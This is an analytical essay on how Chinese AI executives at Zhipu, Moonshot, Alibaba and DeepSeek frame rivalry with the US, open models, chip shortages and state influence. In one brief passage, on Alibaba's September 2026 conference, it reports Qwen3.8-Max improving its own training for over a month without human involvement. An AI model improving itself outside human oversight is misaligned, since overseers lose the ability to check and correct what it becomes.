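But admitting to a gap can also make it easier to ask the government for help. On the closing panel, the moderator asked how likely it was that a Chinese company would lead the world in three to five years. Lin said 20 per cent. Tang gave no number, but conceded that China was behind in research, especially in company laboratories, and put his hopes in younger researchers willing to take risks. He said people like Lin needed more time for creative work, and that the government might be able to help.

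Tang's 11 July 2026 memo to staff about AGI and Zhipu's next two years set goals for the company, as the listing-day letter had.

### Zhang Peng on the Chinese path

When an interviewer at Xueqiu asked Zhang what the United States and China were competing over, he called it a competition between two development paths. He said the American path concentrates capital in a few companies and pushes for the furthest frontier. It is harder for China to concentrate resources this way, so it advances steadily, tries not to fall too far behind, and turns each stage of progress into something industry can use. He compared this to laying eggs along the way. He said the top American firms go from zero to one, while China goes from one to ten and from ten to a hundred.

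Liang described the same division of labour in 2024 and wanted China to outgrow it. Zhang presents it as a strength, and thinks it will probably last because it has historical and cultural roots. His version suits investors, who like to hear that a company will earn money before it reaches AGI. But Zhipu's revenue is still very small relative to its market value.

The description doesn't fit Zhipu especially well either, because Zhang's account of the company sounds much like the path he had just called American. When the interviewer asked whether research money went mainly to better models or better products, Zhang said models. He also said that AGI had been the goal since the company's first day, and that the company's biggest advantage was its willingness to leave other things alone.

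He expected the market to support several general-purpose model companies for a long time, and saw no sign that one would take the whole market. On that view, Zhipu's success does not require any American company to do badly, and nothing he said amounts to a claim of rivalry.

### Yang Zhilin's career

Yang Zhilin earned his bachelor's degree from Tsinghua in 2015 and finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in four years, about two years faster than is usual in the United States. He led the work on XLNet, an improved method of training language models that other researchers have cited more than 10,000 times. He returned to China in 2019, though his adviser, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, told The Wire China that Apple had tried to hire Yang and that he could have gone on to Stanford or MIT.

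Salakhutdinov remembers his student giving a personal reason for going home: "If I don't do a start up, I will always regret it." This account is second-hand, and the student might not have mentioned a patriotic reason to his adviser in Pittsburgh even if he had one.

Yang founded Moonshot in 2023 with three other Tsinghua graduates. Its Chinese name means "dark side of the moon", after the Pink Floyd album. Alibaba and Microsoft both invested. The company kept its first Kimi models closed and began releasing models openly only after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Kyle Chan, a Princeton researcher, told The Wire China that following a leading company is safer than not following it. So although Yang now describes openness as a Chinese path, Moonshot adopted it fairly late and had DeepSeek's commercial example to follow.

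### Yang's technical talks and how the press reported them

Yang's talk at AGI-Next was so full of formulas that ChinaTalk only summarised it. He explained how Moonshot had doubled what a model learns from each token of training data, and why long context, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, matters for agents that work through many steps. The summary calls Kimi K2 "China's first agent model", though the phrase may be the summariser's. On why anyone should keep developing AGI, Yang quoted Kimi's answer that giving it up would mean giving up the upper bound of human civilisation. He was not on the panel, so nobody asked him about China's chances of leading.

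In an earlier interview in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*, the sentence his interviewers remembered after two hours was "Lossless long context is everything."

Comparing two articles by the same reporter shows where some of the national language comes from. On 18 March 2026, Beijing time, Yang spoke at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference. Li (2026), in *月之暗面Kimi杨植麟 GTC 2026 演讲*, covered the speech for Huanqiu, the website of the state newspaper Global Times. Yang named three ways to improve models: learning more from each token, handling longer context, and getting many agents to work in parallel. He argued that several standard components of language models were eight or nine years old and held back progress. Li reported all this as engineering, with no national theme.

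A week later Yang gave a keynote at the opening of the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. He again named the three routes and criticised the same old components. This time the headline was about Yang exporting a "Chinese solution" for the age of intelligence, and Li (2026), in *2026中关村论坛*, began with a Chinese team breaking the industry's ten-year-old standards. But Li's direct quotations from Yang do not mention China. He said that building large models means turning more energy into intelligence, and that people could now challenge much of what they had taken as standard.

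Li may have left something out of either article, but the simplest explanation is that Yang gave much the same talk twice and the national meaning came from the occasion and the newsroom.

### The People's Daily article

The most nationalist text under Yang's name is a May 2026 article for People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. The English version, *Positioning Chinese large models as a foundation for global innovation*, says that people used to talk about China's huge number of users and many applications, but that the country now also has "self-developed" models that can compete with the world's best. It adds that Chinese open models led global downloads in 2025 and offer a path distinct from closed systems, and that Moonshot hopes to contribute "Chinese insights and strength" to global innovation.

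This is a contribution claim, and it reads like a reply to Liang's 2024 complaint about freeriding. The article also contains an independence claim. Moonshot had redesigned the residual connection, which carries each layer's output to later layers of a model, and the new design supposedly lets more kinds of Chinese chips run large models. That claim covers only running finished models, so Moonshot could make it while training on Nvidia's chips.

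According to a note at the end, the article was "compiled and edited" from Yang's interview with Gu Yekai, a People's Daily reporter, so the first-person wording is partly Gu's. On 27 May the state-run Science and Technology Daily printed many of the same sentences, in slightly different English, as the work of its own journalist. That article, *Chinese Large Models Lead Global Innovation* (Qi, 2026), clearly attributes only a remark about users and applications to Yang. It presents the line about models that rival the world's best as the newspaper's own statement.

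The claim about chips fared even worse. Qi kept the sentence about what "the new technology" does for Chinese chips but dropped the one about the residual connection, so the reader can't tell which technology it means. In Li's reports of the two March talks, Yang explained the same redesign as a way to train models more efficiently and improve their reasoning, without connecting it to Chinese chips. He may well have made that connection when Gu asked, but it appears only in the newspaper versions, and a party newspaper would want to bring it out.

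The technical details and the claims about Kimi's customers abroad very probably come from Yang. The sentences about China's place in the world could be his, Gu's or an editor's. We can say only that he let them appear under his name, which would not harm the head of a Beijing company, though refusing might.

Yang's technical message hardly changes from one audience to the next, and the nation appears mostly where a state journalist has written the text, so it would go too far to say that he turns into a nationalist for state media. Tang, by contrast, sounds gloomier when he assesses China's position in front of researchers than when he describes his ambitions in a letter to staff.

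### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Xi Jinping opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on the 17th. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses only some of them for each token, and can take in up to a million tokens at once. It immediately ranked first on the evaluation platform Arena for front-end coding, the programming of what users see on a screen. It was the most expensive Chinese model so far, but still cost half as much to use as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Bank of America analysts cited in *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own* (O'Brien, 2026).

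O'Brien thought the timing was probably not a coincidence. That is plausible, although a company with a major model to announce might have chosen that week anyway because the industry's attention was on Shanghai.

In *仅靠模型突破成就不了AI大产业*, Zhu and Jiang (2026) relay Moonshot's own description of K3, which lists its specifications and its uses in long programming tasks, knowledge work and agents. In its other announcement, on 19 July, the company said that requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecast and were close to the limit of its computing cluster. It stopped selling new consumer subscriptions to protect existing users, and said it would add compute faster. Neither message presents K3 as a victory for China. O'Brien's launch report quotes neither Yang nor anyone else at Moonshot, but it does quote Yang's old adviser, who called the model a huge win "for the open-source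 community".

Within days, state media were describing K3 in national terms. Global Times' *Why have China's large AI models taken the world by storm* (2026) presented it as evidence of a "Chinese approach" that differs from the West's more closed one. Yang's People's Daily article had drawn nearly the same contrast two months earlier, but Global Times belongs to the People's Daily group, so the similarity is weak evidence that the phrasing was originally Yang's. Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* called K3 a member of the "China team".

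Moonshot, a partner of Huawei, has not disclosed which chips it used to build K3, so outsiders cannot judge whether the model supports a claim of independence. Zhu and Jiang, engineers at a Chinese institute for the industrial internet, warned in August that publishing a model's weights does not put the whole technology under Chinese control. They thought Moonshot's own planning might partly explain the suspended subscriptions, but they also cited China's limited supply of high-end chips. In May the People's Daily article had praised Moonshot's technology for letting more Chinese chips run large models, but two months later Moonshot lacked the compute to run its model for customers.

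## What do Alibaba's executives say?

Several executives speak publicly for Alibaba on AI. Joe Tsai, the chairman, often speaks to investors and foreign audiences. Eddie Wu, the chief executive, lays out his plans at Apsara, the company's technology conference in Hangzhou, and engineers and cloud executives appear at summits and on television. Because the speaker usually changes with the audience, a difference in tone may come from the listeners, the speaker's job or a real disagreement. This makes their statements harder to compare than those of Tang Jie and Yang Zhilin, who each addressed several audiences.

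### Joe Tsai and the race without a winner

In April 2024 Tsai said on a podcast run by Norway's sovereign wealth fund that China was possibly two years behind the leading American AI companies. Epoch AI's measurements suggest that the gap was smaller. Tsai also expected China to learn to make advanced chips itself in the long run.

By March 2025 he was questioning American spending. He told an investment conference in Hong Kong that he saw the beginnings of a bubble in data centres, because some companies were building them before they had customers. Alibaba had promised 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) for its own AI infrastructure the month before. This was compatible with his warning, since he objected only to building ahead of demand, but the warning also made a budget far smaller than the American ones look prudent. The warning has not held up well so far, though a bubble could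 still burst. Wu said in September 2026 that demand was very strong and that shortages in the data-centre supply chain were slowing growth worldwide, according to am730's *雲棲大會杭州開幕 阿里國產晶片真武V900 料明年首季量產* (2026).

Tsai made his best-known remark at the All-In Summit, an American technology conference, in September 2025. Telecomlive's *Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai says* (2025) quotes him as saying, "When it comes to AI, there's no such thing as winning the race." He called it a long marathon. He said that the best model is overtaken within a week, and that what counts is how fast people put AI to use. He concluded that the United States should work harder at spreading AI instead of spending billions on larger models.

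The premise is only half right. The top position changes hands often, but only among American companies. According to Epoch AI's figures, the best Chinese model has been at least four months behind since 2023, so the United States has stayed ahead of China even though no American company has led for long.

Tsai's other talks help show whether he was rejecting national competition or shifting it to areas where China is strong. In November 2025 he told an audience at the University of Hong Kong that the true measure of AI's success is how widely people use it. He also listed China's strengths as its energy infrastructure, cheap data centres and many scientists and engineers, according to HKU's *Alibaba Chairman Joe Tsai Spoke on Technological Drivers of China’s Economic Growth* (2025).

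In March 2026, Joe Tsai spoke at the China Development Forum, an official conference in Beijing. The news service etnet, in *【發展論壇】阿里巴巴蔡崇信* (2026), reports that he credited China's progress in AI to state planning of the power grid, a belief in open source, and the world's largest manufacturing sector, whose data can train industrial AI. He repeated that the goal was to spread AI's benefits, not just to build the most advanced model, and said that China's technology industry could offer certainty in uncertain times.

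China may well be ahead on adoption. According to Morgan Stanley figures cited by am730, 77 per cent of workers in China use AI on the job every week, compared with 54 per cent in the United States. But these figures don't measure how much people gain from using AI. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025), the writer afraw describes five weeks among Chinese start-ups and innovation parks, where many products, including an air conditioner that looked like any other, used "AI" as a gimmick to satisfy policy directives and funding requirements.

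Tsai partly redefined the contest in terms that favor China. Countries can still compete to deploy AI fastest, and the strengths he listed were Chinese ones. But he wasn't declaring a rivalry, because he advised the Americans to focus more on deployment too, which he would be unlikely to do if he were determined to beat them at it. The advice wasn't purely generous, since it would have them spend less on the large models where they lead.

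Alibaba's commercial interests explain Tsai's argument for adoption at least as well as patriotism does. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in June 2026, Tsai said that AI could be a $50 trillion market, half of the world's economic output. *'We're all in'* (Ye, 2026) quotes him as doubting that companies which only make models will keep most of the value. Alibaba also sells chips, cloud computing and applications, so it gains if customers and investors share that doubt. Tsai made the case for adoption to audiences in America, Hong Kong and Beijing, and he probably believes it. The reports from Hong Kong and Beijing also include the list of Chinese strengths.

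### Wang Jian on which country contributes more

Wang Jian, now at Zhejiang Lab, also set aside the idea of a race and proposed another measure. He belongs to the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a state advisory body, so his remarks are weak evidence of Alibaba's position.

During the advisory body's annual session in March 2026, he told the state-run China Daily that it was too simple to describe AI as a competition between China and the United States. He said the important question was "which country can make a greater contribution to the world through AI", and that he had always believed China was in a position to make the greatest contribution.

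In *China leads global AI development with its open-weight models*, Jiang (2026) reports Wang's view that publishing code shares a programmer's intellectual effort, while publishing a model's weights also shares the results of the money, electricity and computing power used to train it. Wang thought that by publishing weights China was, in a sense, defining how the new stage of AI development should proceed.

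He is right that open weights save other people the cost of training, but those people still have to pay for the computing that runs the model. A country also contributes by publishing research, which a count of open models leaves out. Liang Wenfeng was referring to that kind of contribution in 2024 when he complained that China was freeriding on Western work.

This claim is about contribution, but it still ranks countries and puts China first. Jiang cites a study that gives it some support, by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts open models. Chinese models had 17.1 per cent of downloads in the year to August 2025, and American models had 15.8 per cent. The lead is narrow, and downloads are a rough guide to use. Wang was also praising something the government had just endorsed. The draft Government Work Report before the legislature that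 week promised support for open-source AI communities.

### January 2026: a researcher, a television guest and a salesman

In one month, three people at Alibaba gave quite different accounts of where the company stood. The first was Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Qwen, who spoke on the closing panel of the AGI-Next summit. Before putting the chance of a Chinese lead in three to five years at 20 per cent, he called the question dangerous, because speakers at such events are expected to be encouraging. He described even 20 per cent as very optimistic.

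His main reason was compute. According to ChinaTalk's translation, he thought the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much computing power as China. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their compute into research on the next generation of models, while Alibaba used the vast majority of its own to serve customers.

Liang's later figure of one twentieth falls within Lin's range, though both are insiders' estimates. The second half of Lin's explanation implies an even wider gap in research compute. If an American laboratory had ten times Alibaba's compute and used half of it for research, while Alibaba could spare only a fifth of its own, the American laboratory would have 25 times as much for research.

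Lin's complaint also shows a drawback of Tsai's strategy. The delivery work that used up Lin's compute consisted of serving customers, which is the adoption by which Tsai measures success. Until more chips arrive, each new customer leaves less compute for training the next model.

Lin saw some hope in the fact that poor laboratories must fit their algorithms closely to their hardware, which he said rich ones have little reason to do. He regretted missing one chance to do so. In 2021 Alibaba's chip team asked him whether models would still use the Transformer three years later, since a new chip takes about that long to produce. He replied that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. The Transformer was still standard in 2026, and he wished he had pushed the chip team harder.

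He also described a contribution that had little to do with China. A colleague had persuaded him to release a small model so that students without much hardware could finish their degrees, and Qwen gained support for more languages after Koreans told him it didn't understand Korean at all. He said that if the goal isn't to help all of humanity, it might be better not to do the work at all.

Fifteen days after the summit, the state broadcaster CCTV aired a discussion of why Chinese models were becoming a global foundation for AI. Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation* translates the programme. The host asked Zhou Jingren, chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud, how people abroad saw Chinese AI. He answered that "we" had gone in two years from being followers to being firmly in the global first tier. He could have meant Alibaba or China, and either would have fitted the discussion.

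Zhou based his argument for openness on the same shortage of computing power that worried Lin. Only a few companies can afford enough of it for advanced AI, he said, so the technology could end up controlled by a few giants, and open models let others take part. He also said that Chinese models were gaining the potential to help shape technical standards, "not just follow them", and that open source was helping China find its own technological path.

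Both men could be right, since a company can be in the first tier and still have only a one-in-five chance of leading it. But Zhou left out China's compute shortage, which Lin had put first. Wang Qian, a robotics founder and guest on the programme, said that China still had gaps in computing power and semiconductors. CCTV broadcast his remark, so the subject was not forbidden, and Zhou's omission looks more like an executive's choice of emphasis. Two days later, Alibaba Cloud published excerpts from the discussion on its WeChat account.

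Liu Weiguang, a senior vice-president at Alibaba Cloud, described the business in the same month without any such national theme. 陳 (2026) reports in *阿里雲劍指2026* that the company aimed to win 80 per cent of the year's growth in China's AI cloud market, of which it held 35.8 per cent in the first half of 2025. Most of the companies it would have to beat to reach this target are Chinese. Liu compared Alibaba Cloud to a waterworks that maintains the source, the treatment plant and the pipes.

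### Eddie Wu's path to superintelligence

Wu's Apsara speech of September 2025 was about humanity and Alibaba, and hardly about China. Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* (2025) provides the full text in English. Wu said that AGI now appeared inevitable but was only a beginning, and that artificial superintelligence (ASI), which surpasses human abilities and improves itself, would follow.

He described three stages of AI development. In the first, AI learned from human writing on the internet. In the second, which he said had already begun, AI acts for people by using tools and writing code. In the third, AI would surpass people, which would require raw data from the physical world and the ability to learn by itself. He said a carmaker's AI with access to all the data from the company's vehicles might design a far better car than people who rely on customer surveys. Eventually, he said, models would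 improve their own training systems and architecture.

Wu promised that AGI would free people from 80 per cent of routine work, and said ASI might solve problems in medicine, energy and climate, and even make interstellar travel possible. He gave no date for ASI, but was more specific about what Alibaba would sell. He expected large models to replace today's operating systems and run on perhaps five or six giant cloud platforms worldwide, and he wanted Qwen to become the Android of this new era.

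Wu mentioned China three times, twice when thanking software developers and once when calling Alibaba's cloud infrastructure the country's best. He did not mention the United States, export controls or catching up. He did not present Alibaba's plans as a service to the nation, though a listener could take pride in a Chinese company having such plans.

Others interpreted Wu's speech in national terms. afraw called it the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. Large companies had avoided grand visions since 2020, when Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulation and the authorities then stopped the share listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant. afraw thought DeepSeek's success had changed the mood, and saw the speech as a sign that Chinese companies would now offer the world their own accounts of the future. But afraw also noted that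 Wu had borrowed heavily from Silicon Valley.

Wu has kept to these themes. That November, zhangxinyue (2025) reported a speech in which he said AGI was already a reality. This is a bolder claim than "inevitable", but the wording is the reporter's paraphrase. In March 2026, Alibaba combined its main AI teams under him in the Alibaba Token Hub, according to Zawya's *Alibaba positions for accelerated AI growth in second half of 2026* (2026). His speeches are therefore a good guide to where the company is spending its money.

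At the next Apsara conference, on 22 September 2026, Wu estimated that machines do less than 3 per cent as much thinking as humans, and predicted that they would one day do more than 1,000 times as much. Machines would then do 99.9 per cent of all thinking, the same share he said they already do of physical work. The last two figures are consistent with each other, but there is no agreed unit for thinking, so Wu was guessing at the current figure and expressing a hope about the future one. Alibaba's English press release was more cautious, and began his sentence about 1,000 times human capacity with "if" (Alibaba, 2026).

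He now had a more definite route to superintelligence, called recursive self-improvement, in which a model finds its own weaknesses, designs experiments and helps train a better version of itself. *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事* (李, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-Max did this for more than a month without human involvement. This process and other training methods raised the model's score on the Artificial Analysis index from 40 to 45.

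Zaobao's *阿里CEO：未来机器会承担99.9%的思考工作* (2026) reports that Wu compared AI to photography, which did not end painting but freed painters from having to produce a likeness. He wanted machines to take on the heavy tasks and leave people time, creativity and the enjoyment of beautiful things.

### Alibaba's own chips

Wu did appeal to national standing when he presented a chip at the same conference. He called the Zhenwu V900, designed by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, "China's most powerful domestically developed AI chip", according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026). The comparison is only with other Chinese chips. The V900 has three times the computing power of its predecessor and can both train and run models with trillions of parameters. Mass production is due to begin in the first quarter of 2027, so ordinary customers have yet to test Wu's claim.

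According to Geopolitechs, the state broadcaster CCTV had said the year before that an earlier T-Head processor was comparable to Nvidia's H20. The H20 was not Nvidia's best chip. By then, Alibaba was using its own chips to train smaller models, partly replacing Nvidia's.

Descriptions of the new chip vary by speaker. Alibaba's English press release calls its chips "proprietary", which refers to who owns the design, while Wu's phrase also refers to the country. *云栖大会，看见AI“智以致用”* (2026), an article in the provincial party newspaper Zhejiang Daily, presents the chip as part of "independent and controllable" (*zizhu kekong*) computing infrastructure, a standard phrase in Chinese technology policy. Reports of Wu's speech do not attribute that phrase to him, and the most political wording came from official media, as it did with Yang Zhilin.

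Alibaba has been open about its ties to American chipmakers. Nvidia was the conference's top-ranked partner, with Intel and AMD in lower tiers, according to the technology site IT之家 in *阿里吴泳铭* (2026). At the 2025 conference, Alibaba announced that it would build Nvidia's robotics software into its own platform. Alibaba is therefore claiming that it can supply some of its own chips, which is a much weaker claim than saying it can do without Nvidia.

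Calling the V900 China's best AI chip helps Alibaba sell shares to investors as well as the chip itself. 聯合新聞網's *阿里推最強AI晶片槓輝達 真武V900明年Q1量產* (2026) cites Bloomberg reports that Alibaba hopes to challenge Nvidia with the V900 and plans to list T-Head on the stock market. Alibaba also raised about $10.2 billion in August by issuing new shares.

One technical result from the conference bears on Lin's regret about 2021. 李 reports that Qwen3.8-Max adapted the software that runs another Qwen model to an unfamiliar T-Head chip, and nearly doubled how much work the chip could do. In a separate experiment, it redesigned part of a chip to take up 42 per cent less space. These are Alibaba's own figures, but they support Liang's argument that AI can write much of the software Chinese chips have lacked. Supply is the harder problem, and how far Alibaba can reduce its reliance on Nvidia will depend largely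 on how many chips T-Head ships. Wu expects annual shipments to rise sharply over the next few years.

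## Why do they speak this way?

The Chinese government can invest in an AI company, buy its products, tell it which chips to use and stop its founder from going abroad. Foreign customers and young researchers also influence these companies, and they often want to hear something different. An executive who talks about self-reliance may believe in it, be using the language officials expect, or only be describing a shortage of chips.

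### Meetings with the premier and the president

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Later that day, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, went to Zhongnanhai, the leadership compound in Beijing, where Premier Li Qiang was hearing opinions on his draft Government Work Report. Liang was the only one of the nine speakers from a language-model company, according to Geopolitechs. State television summarised the meeting without quoting him. Hangzhou Municipal Government's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng joins premier's roundtable* (2025) adds only that he shared his insights into the AI industry. Outsiders therefore cannot compare what he tells officials with what he tells investors.

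ChinaTalk's *Deepseek Meets Li Qiang, Data Labeling Subsidies, Taiwan's Debt, Automation Optimism* (2025) interprets the invitation as political recognition, with drawbacks as well as benefits. A "national champion" can more easily get investment and government contracts, but officials also watch it more closely and may ask for a golden share, a small state stake with special rights. Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan* reports that the head of MiniMax, another Chinese AI model company, spoke at the same annual event a year later.

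Xi Jinping met with entrepreneurs on 17 February 2025. Liang and Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, sat in the front row, but neither was among the six who spoke, according to Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*. Sinocism's *Xi Jinping emphasized at the private enterprise symposium* (2025) translates Xi as asking business owners for "patriotic passion" and more independent innovation. The Chinese word he used, *baoguo*, means serving or repaying one's country. The official English version, Xinhua's *Xi urges healthy, high-quality development of private sector* (2025), uses the milder "patriotism". Xi had made similar requests of entrepreneurs in 2018 and 2020, so he was addressing private business in general, not AI companies in particular.

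Alibaba's executives know how much official favour matters to their business. Jack Ma had largely stayed out of public view since the authorities stopped Ant's share listing in 2020, and RIETI, a Japanese research institute, says his presence at the meeting signalled a move from strict regulation towards support. Fortune (2025) reported that rumours of such a meeting had already helped push Alibaba's shares to their highest level since 2022.

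Within two days of the meeting, one guest was using the official wording. Xu Ming, who founded the satellite company GalaxySpace, said he was now "more determined to pursue technological innovation and self-reliance", according to Yicai's *China Holds First High-Level Symposium on Private Economy in Six Years* (2025). He may already have wanted self-reliance, since his company builds satellites, but the timing suggests that he was echoing the meeting.

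### Official guidance on chips

After R1's success, regulators encouraged DeepSeek to switch from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues*. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a successful training run for its next model and had to delay the launch.

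In late 2025 the authorities went further and required new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, Reuters reported in *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (Free Malaysia Today, 2025). Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. One private company with state funding had to suspend a project in the north-west before breaking ground. Reuters' sources did not know whether the guidance covered the whole country, but it could affect many data centres because most in China have received some state money.

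Companies that need official permission to buy from Nvidia have a good reason to praise Chinese chips in public. The US approved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip in early 2026, but the Chinese government restricted purchases. In July it planned to let selected companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, buy limited numbers if they explained why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who saw this as a way to relieve the chip shortage temporarily while Chinese chipmakers improved.

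### Permission to travel

In 2025, Chinese authorities advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, according to the Wall Street Journal. By May 2026, they required some of those at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before traveling abroad. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in the Straits Times, says officials chose people for their importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer.

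The travel restrictions came amid a dispute over Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore before Meta bought it for $2 billion. Beijing told Meta to undo the purchase and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. Bloomberg's sources said the restrictions were not necessarily connected with the case.

AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that on 15 September China announced wider exit bans, including for people it considers a danger to the country's industrial or technological security. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that some executives' spouses and children also needed permission to leave the country, even for short trips. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Bloomberg report, adds that the internet regulator was investigating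 DeepSeek and Moonshot over suspicions that they had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude.

Executives who need an official's approval for a family holiday, or whose companies are under investigation, have reason not to annoy the government, even though none of these measures dictates what they say.

### Openness as an official narrative

In his first keynote at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, in July 2026, Xi said China would provide AI as an international public good and promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. *World AI Conference sends new signals on China's AI development* (People's Daily, 2026) then described China as turning "from a follower into a source of reference for the world".

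The government has its own reasons for wanting Chinese models to spread. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in DigiChina's *Forum* that their popularity is a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, because the United States offers few cheap, open alternatives.

Xi's government and the companies seem to have borrowed this language from each other. Liang complained in 2024 that China was always a follower, two years before the newspaper announced that it no longer was one. Kristy Loke, in the Shanghai reports by Graylin and colleagues, says that openness was already part of Chinese policy, but that the success of DeepSeek-V3 led Beijing to emphasise it more. By May 2026, when People's Daily published Yang Zhilin's article, a founder who praised open models was repeating an approved message.

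Chinese AI companies may release open models more for commercial reasons than political ones, as Graylin concluded from his visit to Shanghai. Heads of these companies told him that Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed was a business choice, not a political one.

### Money at home and abroad

The state's direct stake in DeepSeek appears to be tiny. The state AI fund's one billion yuan would have bought about 0.25 per cent of the company, which Jiang reports was worth about 400 billion yuan after the investment. The much larger national chip fund did not lead the round, though some observers had expected it to.

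A stake that small gives the state little control unless it comes with special rights. Graylin makes a stronger case for financial influence. He thinks DeepSeek's valuation rests on its reputation as a national champion and on an expectation of long-term state support. If he is right, looking patriotic is worth money to DeepSeek even if the state invests no more in it.

Companies without a hedge fund behind them need public money more. ChinaTalk put local governments' share of investment at roughly 80 per cent in early 2025, after foreign venture capital had retreated. The state is also an important customer for Zhipu, and companies that supply government offices can use self-reliance as a selling point.

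Foreign buyers have the opposite effect. Graylin found that Chinese users pay very little for text models and general assistants, so most revenue growth comes from abroad. He also reports that companies planning to expand overseas often resist government offers to buy shares, because state ownership can put off foreign customers.

Alibaba has a further reason for restraint. It is lobbying to get off American restriction lists, and presenting its AI work as a service to the Chinese state would weaken its case. This helps explain why Joe Tsai sounds so relaxed about national competition when he speaks abroad. It may also explain why Moonshot announced Kimi K3 without patriotic language, though launch announcements usually focus on the product.

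### Recruiting researchers

In July 2024 Liang said that the chance to work on the hardest problems attracts the best recruits, as Reuters reports in Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*. National purpose could add to this appeal for graduates who want to show that Chinese researchers can do original work, and Liang did talk about training China's own top researchers. But there is little evidence that a sense of national purpose brings people back to China. The only recorded reason for Yang's return from Pittsburgh is that he wanted to start a company.

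Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says China has done a "very good job" of bringing talent back. American companies offer some researchers tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, he told Information Age for *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Few Chinese start-ups could match that, so they have to offer something other than money, such as an appeal to patriotism. China's travel restrictions on AI experts could make that appeal less effective. Walsh joked that trips home might now be "one way journeys", and Bloomberg warned that the restrictions might push ambitious engineers to leave earlier in their careers.

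### Conviction

An executive who believes what he says is likely to say much the same in private as in public, to have said it before it brought any reward, and to act on it even when that is expensive.

Liang comes closest to meeting these tests. He accused Chinese companies of free-riding six months before the premier first invited him, and most of his criticism was of his own country. In the leaked transcript, he said he was buying Huawei chips mainly to help Huawei with its software. That looks like conviction, but regulators had already pushed DeepSeek towards Huawei, so he may partly have been doing what they wanted.

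Liang's belief in open release also seems genuine, though not especially patriotic. In Reuters' translation of the 2024 interview, he said that a company which shares its work "will have soft power", a phrase people normally use about countries.

There is much less evidence about the others, because little of what they say in private has become public. Tang Jie's letters to staff show only that he wants employees to share his ambitions.

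### A real shortage of chips

If executives are describing a real constraint, their claims should change with the supply of chips and include figures. People with nothing to gain from sounding patriotic should also make the same claims.

Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres "sets everyone back in China". *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 and might move half its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers. Eddie Wu said Alibaba might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Moonshot warned that its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of every six months.

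Lau and Wu had no patriotic reason to invent the bad news they gave shareholders. Their complaints also fit an estimate by the advisory firm Hutong Research, cited in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, that overseas data centres supply about 30 per cent of Chinese companies' AI computing power. Many companies treated Chinese chips as a back-up before the rule, but now they have to rely on those chips more, whatever they think of self-reliance as a policy.

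But Beijing is also partly responsible for the shortage. When Liang told investors in May that nobody could get Nvidia's chips, Washington had already approved the H200, and the Chinese government was restricting purchases. American rules still barred the newer Blackwell chips that he most wanted. Executives who blame only Washington leave out Beijing's role, which would be awkward to mention in China.

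A chip shortage cannot explain everything these executives say. Zhipu said in early 2025 that American restrictions would not materially affect its business, though a plain description of its situation would have included the risk to its chip supply. A shortage also does not explain why executives say that China should contribute more to the world.

### Official language

If executives are adapting to what officials want, policy phrases should appear mostly in state media and at official events. Yang's People's Daily article fits this pattern, but it is weak evidence about Yang himself, because state journalists probably wrote some of its language about the nation.

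Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended the Shanghai conference, describes in DigiChina's *Forum* how the language spreads. She writes that officials and academics used careful wording on stage to signal policy, and that companies would interpret this wording and might benefit from "aligning with" it.

The pressure is real, but it does not determine what people say. Lin Junyang gave his low estimate of China's chances on a public stage in Beijing. Liang has received more official attention than most founders yet has said very little in public, though silence can also be a way to avoid trouble.

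Some people in the Chinese industry also think the patriotic account of open models is exaggerated. Tang said in January that Chinese laboratories were playing in open source to make themselves feel good, and the engineers Zhu and Jiang warned that open weights do not give China control of the whole technology. These comments suggest that Chinese specialists can recognise the official story and discount it.

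The chip shortage explains most of the talk about independence from Nvidia, and much of what Liang says about originality comes from conviction. Official language best explains the phrases about China's place in the world, which come mostly from state media. It is harder to tell why founders praise openness, because at present they can believe in it, profit from it and please the government at the same time.

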